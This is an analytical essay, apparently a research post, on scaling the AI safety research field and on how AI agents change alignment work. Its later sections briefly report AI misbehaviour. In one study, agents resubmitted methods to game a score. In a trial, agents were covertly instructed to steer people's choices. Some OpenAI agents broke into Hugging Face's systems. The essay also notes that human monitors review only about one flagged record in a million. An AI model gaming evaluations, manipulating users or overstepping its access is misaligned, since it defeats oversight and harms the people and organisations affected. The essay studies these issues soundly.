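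Growth of 47% a year is more than twice the 21% that McAleese observed, but far too slow for Hobbhahn's preferred schedule. Growing tenfold in two years requires growth of 216% a year. At 47%, a tenfold increase takes six years and Hobbhahn's thousandfold increase takes 18. A field of 1,000 people would reach 4,000 in a little under four years and 11,000 in a little over six.

The result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured:

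| Change to the model | Annual growth | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 6.0 |
| Each supervisor trains six people a year | 70% | 4.4 |
| Two thirds of trainees become supervisors | 70% | 4.4 |
| One tenth of trainees become supervisors | 21% | 12.3 |
| Trainees can supervise after one year | 100% | 3.3 |
| Trainees can supervise after five years | 32% | 8.2 |
| A tenth of supervisors leave each year | 41% | 6.8 |

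An active mentor can plausibly train three people a year. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per intake, so someone who mentored in all three intakes would train between three and four people a year. But a ten-week placement is a small part of a researcher's training, and most mentors also have a full-time research job.

For very fast growth, the most important factor is how long trainees take to become supervisors. For the field to grow tenfold every two years, each supervisor would have to train about 65 people a year if trainees took three years to become supervisors, but only six or seven if they took one. Training more people also doesn't increase the number of supervisors during the first two years, because none of the new trainees are ready to supervise yet.

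The delay may be shorter than three years for some people. Hobbhahn thought that many fairly junior researchers would already make good mentors, for example because they had managed people in other jobs. Employers could also hire faster by giving each supervisor more people, but MATS's interviewees expected the quality of supervision to suffer.

### Getting more from each supervisor

Kidd told Haimes that the easiest gain would come from training more Amplifiers, people who manage and support research. They do much the same job as technical program managers in software companies. If a research manager took over half the work of supervising, such as planning projects and checking progress, a supervisor could train six people a year instead of three, and the growth rate in the model would rise to 70%. If the manager took over only a quarter, the supervisor could train four, and the growth rate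 would rise to 55%.

A research manager who isn't a strong researcher can keep a project on schedule but may not be able to judge whether it is worth doing. Trainees need to learn that judgement before they can supervise anyone, so research managers probably do more to increase the number of trainees than to shorten the time each one takes to become a supervisor.

Good managers are also hard to hire. Kairos and Constellation argue that program managers, operations staff and other generalists are now scarcer than researchers. In their experience, a research opening gets dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research opening often gets five or fewer, even from hundreds of applications.

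Their evidence is partly anecdotal, and they published it to announce a three-month residency for such people. They also set a demanding standard, counting applicants as qualified only if they are competent, know AI safety well and care strongly about its aims. They accept that employers can hire accountants and lawyers without this background, but say program managers need it to recognise good opportunities. An employer willing to teach capable managers about AI safety would find more candidates.

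Kairos and Constellation also point out that non-research programs will train only about 300 people in 2026. But they estimate that only a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, while a few thousand do research. Research and non-research programs therefore each train very roughly one person a year for every person already doing that kind of work. The shortage of qualified applicants is better evidence for their claim than the small number of programs.

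The shortage may be partly because beginners have few places to learn. In a discussion of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, a reader suggested that poor research usually does little harm beyond wasting a mentor's time, while poor operations work can seriously damage an organisation. Another reader confirmed that this made organisations reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff.

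Employers could also spend less time on each hiring decision. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials that would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. A four-week trial is a third as long as a three-month project, so an employer could assess only three times as many people with the same weekly effort per candidate. To assess four or five times as many, supervisors would have to give each candidate less attention each week.

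Employers in the same interviews said that even three months was often too short to tell people who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision, which is an argument against short trials. A four-week trial might show whether someone can program and get on with the team, but it would be worse at identifying future supervisors. MATS reported interest in a structured reference from each fellow's mentor, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. Such a reference would use what the mentor had already learned, although mentors might be reluctant to write frankly about people they like.

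### New organisations and bounties

Hobbhahn's main remedy was to start more organisations. He thought that people could learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work while it developed its own ideas. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good colleagues and computing power but little reason to train many newcomers.

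A reader asked whether anyone able to found an organisation would achieve more as a manager at an existing one. Hobbhahn agreed that most people should stay where they were, but thought that existing organisations were hiring too slowly to give a new manager a full team. Some founders also have ideas that no existing organisation wants to pursue. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research, was more cautious. She wrote that new organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding such an organisation than for funding its founder's training.

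Kidd criticised this kind of caution in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He claimed that funders had sometimes deliberately held back young organisations' growth, and that the field gave founders too little status compared with researchers. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, as he is a founder himself. A reader replied that founders must constantly make difficult judgements without a mentor, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. The reader wanted more good founders, but expected many new organisations to be mediocre and thought most attempts to start an interpretability organisation would fail.

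New organisations help most if their founders can already supervise. A founder who leaves a management job does not add a supervisor to the field, though their old employer may promote someone to fill the gap. An inexperienced founder starts supervising sooner than an employer would have allowed, which shortens the delay in the model but may lower the quality of the training.

Another proposal would require almost no supervision. Organisations would publish research questions with a cash bounty for a good answer, and anyone could try to earn it. Software companies already pay bounties for finding security flaws, and some use the bounties to identify people to hire.

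A MATS mentor doubted that this would save time, because someone has to check the answers, and it is hard to write a question that is both important and precise. Suppose 30 people answer one question and each answer takes four hours to check. The same 120 hours would be enough to mentor six fellows for two hours a week each over ten weeks. The fellows would also get advice while they worked, whereas people whose answers were rejected might learn very little.

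Someone hoping to do alignment research said they could live on a grant of £40,000 a year while working towards an extra £20,000 bounty, but could not risk nine months without pay for a likely £60,000. Bounties therefore favour people with savings unless a funder also pays researchers' living costs. Bounties would work best for small problems whose answers a computer can score, such as finding an attack that gets past a particular safeguard.

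### Recruiting people who can already supervise

The most direct way to avoid the three-year delay is to recruit experienced researchers from other fields. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay published in August 2026, gives the example of Vannevar Bush, an engineer who obtained authority and money from President Roosevelt to organise American research during the Second World War. Bush personally recruited a handful of senior figures, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, who then brought in many of the country's physicists.

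The essay urges AI safety funders to approach the people they need instead of waiting for applications, and to offer grants large enough for whole computer science groups to change direction. For example, research on how to verify that AI developers are keeping an agreement borrows an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied how to deal with people who will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. The essay found no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered them money to continue their work.

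A private offer would leave no public record, so this is weak evidence of neglect. The essay also notes that the UK's Alignment Project already funds several cryptographers. But the general argument is strong, because a professor who changes subject brings years of experience supervising and often several trained researchers. If a field with 100 supervisors grew at 47% a year, it would have about 215 after two years. To reach 1,000 by then, it would have to recruit nearly 800 from outside.

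The chemists who fled Nazi Germany are an encouraging precedent, because many American inventors entered their areas of chemistry after they arrived. Bush's case is less similar to alignment, because the physicists he needed had a war to win and the government could offer them laboratories and a clear goal. A professor today can accept a grant and describe existing work as alignment research without changing it much. Wentworth would expect this to happen often, because experienced researchers also prefer problems on which they can make steady progress. A funder could reduce this risk by first agreeing on a specific problem with the professor and paying for a few months of joint work with an alignment researcher.

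### What the new money has changed

When Hobbhahn wrote in 2023, several readers thought that money was the main limit, and some organisations were hardly hiring because they could not afford to. Funding has since grown much faster than the number of researchers. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares funders' giving on AI safety in 2025 with what they are likely to give in 2026, using public figures and some rough estimates. These are the five largest:

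| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Together, they expect to give about $1.7 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. At $300,000 per person per year, the upper end of Hobbhahn's range, the increase would pay for about 4,000 people. Much of it will go to policy, public communication and other work, but the comparison shows how far funding has outgrown the supply of supervisors.

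Funding has also outpaced the supply of people who decide where to spend it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, claims that a new grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually go unspent for another year. The organisation had already shifted towards finding founders for projects it wanted to exist, which is close to what the essay on Bush recommends. But this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls to make room for it.

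A reader who had sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why the money was unspent. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some good organisations wanted to depend less on one funder, some could spend more but not effectively enough, and others were waiting for staff to review them. The grantmaker also said that Coefficient Giving could hire only so many young people before it needed more experienced managers, so funders face the same shortage of supervisors as research organisations.

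More money is likely to follow. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company's stock began trading. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and many employees who also plan to give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. On the model's assumptions, a researcher who starts training this autumn would not be ready to supervise until late 2029. Funders who expect large donations next year therefore have good reason to start recruiting and training supervisors before the money arrives.

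## What changes when AI systems do the engineering

The estimate of six engineers per theorist assumed that a theorist has four testable ideas a year and that each takes 1.5 engineer-years to test. If AI systems did most of the programming and each idea took only 0.3 engineer-years to test, a theorist would need 1.2 engineers. A field of 700 people could then have about 320 theorists and 380 engineers, and test about 1,270 ideas a year instead of 400. Alternatively, a field of 220 people could test the original 400 ideas a year.

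Better tools alone would not bring the higher output. A field with 100 theorists and 600 engineers would still have 400 ideas a year, and 120 engineers could test them all. The other 480 engineers would have to come up with ideas of their own or find other work. Testing three times as many ideas would also take roughly three times as much computing power.

The ratio changes again if AI also helps with ideas. If it made theorists five times as productive too, each would have 20 ideas a year and need six engineers, as before. The best mix depends on whether AI helps only with engineering or also with ideas.

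### How much of the engineering AI already does

AI companies now give much of their programming to *agents*, AI systems that write code, run it and fix errors over many steps without a person directing each one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, including Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its software.

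The share of code written by AI overstates how much work AI saves, because people still have to explain what they want and correct the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more useful measure, the share of research tasks that agents finish on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

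If agents did 46% of the engineering on every idea and were no help with the rest, the time per idea would fall from 1.5 engineer-years to about 0.8, and a theorist would need 3.2 engineers. If agents did 80%, a theorist would need 1.2. These estimates are rough, because an agent that fails may still save someone time, and one that appears to succeed may leave mistakes to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

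OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents make each person about two thirds more productive. This estimate relies on answers to a hypothetical question, though.

Agents are expensive for heavy users. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's usage in October came to $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is twice the maximum Hobbhahn suggested in 2023 for a researcher's salary and computing combined. OpenAI presumably pays less, but a non-profit that worked the same way would have to pay close to the list price.

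### Agents working on ten alignment failures

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program reported a direct comparison between AI and human ideas for alignment (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They had teams of AI agents reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, the agents worked on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

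Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Four other agents first surveyed the published research, and then the five worked in repeated cycles for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent read the survey and its team's earlier results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before trying it. Another AI system checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. Agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

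The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark, or standard test:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method left even one benchmark unimproved, its combined score was zero. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

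To collect human ideas, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers through the data company Surge AI. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to specify what the model should learn and how to produce the training data. They could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented the 30 accepted ideas, trained the model three times with each, and scored the results in the same way.

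The humans' ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor it trained on, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

### Why the comparison favoured the agents

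Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. A good idea with a badly chosen setting could score zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were measured with random error, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, it would be about one standard deviation too high. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

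On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were much the same. Both trained the model on its own honest answers, so that it would answer a question under pressure as it would without the pressure. The agents refined their method by adding pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true. So the agents' advantage here may have come mostly from being able to test and improve an idea, which is closer to what an Iterator does than to finding a new direction.

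In another part of the experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human proposals and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, but this doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas, because both groups had read the same survey of human research. In a single test on sycophancy, leaving out the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

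The agents also tended to settle on methods favoured in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for stopping jailbreaks, the agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. A field that relied on such agents could test far more ideas but still explore only a few kinds.

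### What the agents' methods achieved

The methods also worked beyond the tests the agents were optimising for. On all ten faults, the top method improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agents had optimised for this audit, and it covers only the ten faults, so the result doesn't show that their data achieved most of what the full training does.

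These results also depended on how people chose to measure each fault. When agents tried to improve the score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document, they closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, they closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. Choosing several tests that together represent the real problem is the sort of work a theorist does, and Chen and colleagues did it before the agents started.

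*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran earlier in 2026. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

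Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and scored 0.23. After five more days, the AI agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days.

Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical, and said that Anthropic had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. This suggests that agents could help with the backlog of experiments that companies described to MATS. But the agents could improve their score only because someone who knew the correct answers could calculate it. When a system is more capable than its supervisors, there may be no one who knows the correct answers.

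### Agents without a score to improve

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data gets inputs unlike those it was trained on. The agents could not look up the answers, and one of each paper's authors graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would.

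The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. They had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate budget for experiments, and full web access. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines, and did all the other engineering except for one bug in the agent software that the researchers fixed. Before the runs, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

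The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They said that the choice of data and experiments was hard to justify and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. In the paper on tables, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work.

The agents' main problems came after their first ideas, which both reviewers noticed were similar to the ones the human authors had started with. The agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then kept to what was left. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their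 money for running the model unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and they might also have preferred their own approach to the question. A run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model and different software gave similar results, so the model and software probably don't explain the failure. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

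The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Agents built on the same model did well when a program could score each attempt within an hour or so, but badly when they had to judge for themselves whether an idea had failed or just needed a better test. AI can already propose reasonable ideas and do much of the engineering, but its research taste, which experienced theorists and the best Iterators both need, is much weaker.

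OpenAI's staff describe something similar, Infobae reports. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those working on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. People may give themselves too much credit, and one researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last. The researchers' accounts changed between two models released about two months apart, which is a reason to take that doubt seriously.

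### Work that is hard to check

The UK's AI Security Institute has made the most detailed argument that human judgement will stay scarce in alignment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next. They argue that even if the agents are not secretly trying to sabotage the work, their research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

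Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from *fuzzy* ones, where there is no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In alignment, these include deciding what can be inferred about a future system's real goals from a set of honesty tests, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk.

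Tests that share an assumption can all fail together, as can research approaches that share one. If ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they miss the fault whenever the assumption is false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. AI agents can't lower that minimum by running more tests that rely on the same assumption.

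Bowkis and colleagues expect the correlated mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots. Developers also train them to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers don't notice. And agents may make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

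Other sciences usually correct such errors when someone builds on a false result and the new work fails. In alignment, the failure might come only after a company has released a dangerous system. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Institute's alignment team, calls tasks with this risk "unsafe to verify". Research that makes AI more capable has fewer such tasks, because developers can usually see from a benchmark whether a change worked. Agents could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if they are equally good at the engineering in both.

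This argument is mostly theoretical so far. Kirgis's reviewers had no trouble recognising bad research, and Chen and colleagues' monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. But neither study can show how many errors the reviewers and monitors missed. Much alignment research also resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a reasonable record of judging results. The argument is strongest for the final decision about whether a system is safe and weakest for routine experiments, such as those on reducing sycophancy.

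People can also fail to check work that they could judge well. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one record in a million. They also cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Requiring a person to approve each decision won't help much if that person nearly always agrees with the agent.

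### Experience and institutions

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 had already seen senior engineers gain the most from agents, because seniors could recognise badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent wrote, and someone later had to rewrite it. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

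This could make the shortage of supervisors worse, because most supervisors started out as juniors. In the earlier model of supervisor growth, halving the number of people each supervisor trains reduces the long-run growth rate from 47% to 30% a year. Agents could offset this if they gave supervisors more time to teach or helped juniors learn faster. But employers have less reason to pay a beginner to learn by doing a task that an agent can do.

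A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, argues that the main barriers to useful automated alignment research are structural, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. More capable agents would not remove these barriers. For example, an agent that finds evidence of a dangerous fault in a company's model would achieve little if nobody there has the authority to delay the release, and outside researchers can't check the finding if the company won't share the model.

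Some recent delays are due more to people than to the limits of models' intelligence. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A more capable model would not shorten that wait unless people trusted it to continue without their input.

### The case for a short burst of automated research

The position paper is a reply to people who expect most alignment work to happen during a critical period of six to 12 months, when AI systems are capable enough to do it but not yet beyond control. Their case rests largely on the number of agents available. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If a tenth of them worked on alignment day and night, and each did as much in an hour as a researcher does in six minutes, they would do the work of about 1,300 people. That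 is more people than work in technical AI safety today, and later agents will be more capable and probably more numerous.

If this is right, much of the work people do now will soon look insignificant, and training thousands of engineers would be a poor use of money. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In the earlier model, someone who starts training this autumn would not be ready to supervise others by then.

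However, the calculation assumes that agents can replace people in every part of research. By Amdahl's formula, if ten years of research is to fit into one year, people can do at most 10% of the work at their old speed. For six months, the limit is 5%. Choosing what to measure, judging surprising results and deciding whether a system is safe could easily take up more than that. A short burst is therefore plausible only if agents acquire good judgement as well as engineering skill, and people have some way to confirm this.

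Automated work would also have to build on existing research. Chen and colleagues' agents used benchmarks and methods that people had developed over several years. Without a reliable test of whether a model is reporting everything it knows, for example, a million agents could not tell whether they had made it do so. Research on such tests would be more valuable if a burst of automated work is coming.

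### Fewer people, or more people to check

The effect on headcount depends mainly on how long it takes to check the agents' work. The table adds checking time to the earlier example, in which a theorist spends three months finding each idea.

| Case | Finding an idea | Engineering | Checking the agents' work | People needed for 400 ideas a year | Ideas 700 people could handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
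| Without AI | 3 months | 18 months | none | 700 | 400 |
| AI does 80% of the engineering | 3 months | 3.6 months | none | 220 | 1,270 |
| The same, with light checking | 3 months | 3.6 months | 1 month | 250 | 1,110 |
| The same, with thorough checking | 3 months | 3.6 months | 6 months | 420 | 670 |
| Thorough checking, and AI also finds most of the ideas | 0.6 months | 3.6 months | 6 months | 340 | 820 |
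| Checkers have to redo most of the research | 3 months | 3.6 months | 18 months | 820 | 340 |

Checking would have to take more than 14 months per idea to cancel out the engineering time saved, which is unlikely for most experiments. Kirgis and colleagues say that an expert needs days to review an agent's paper thoroughly, and a program can check a benchmark score in minutes. To check a claim that a new AI system is safe, however, reviewers may have to repeat the main experiments with different methods, and skipping this to save money would be reckless.

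A field could therefore do today's amount of research with fewer people. But alignment still has many open questions, and each person with good judgement becomes more valuable when experiments are easier to run. OpenAI has responded to better agents by putting more people on safety. The time its staff recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, partly through hiring and partly because researchers moved from other work. That growth sped up after July, when some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so the company was also reacting to what its agents had done.

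The case for hiring hundreds of junior engineers to run standard experiments is weaker than it was when MATS first interviewed employers in early 2024. Employers will have more use for people who can design a test that agents can't pass by accident, notice when a result is too good, and abandon a failing approach. Many of these people will be engineers by training, since someone who has never built an experiment will struggle to tell whether an agent has built one properly. Some should work outside the companies that make the agents, and they should use different models, because a checker who relies on the same model as the researcher is likely to miss the same errors.
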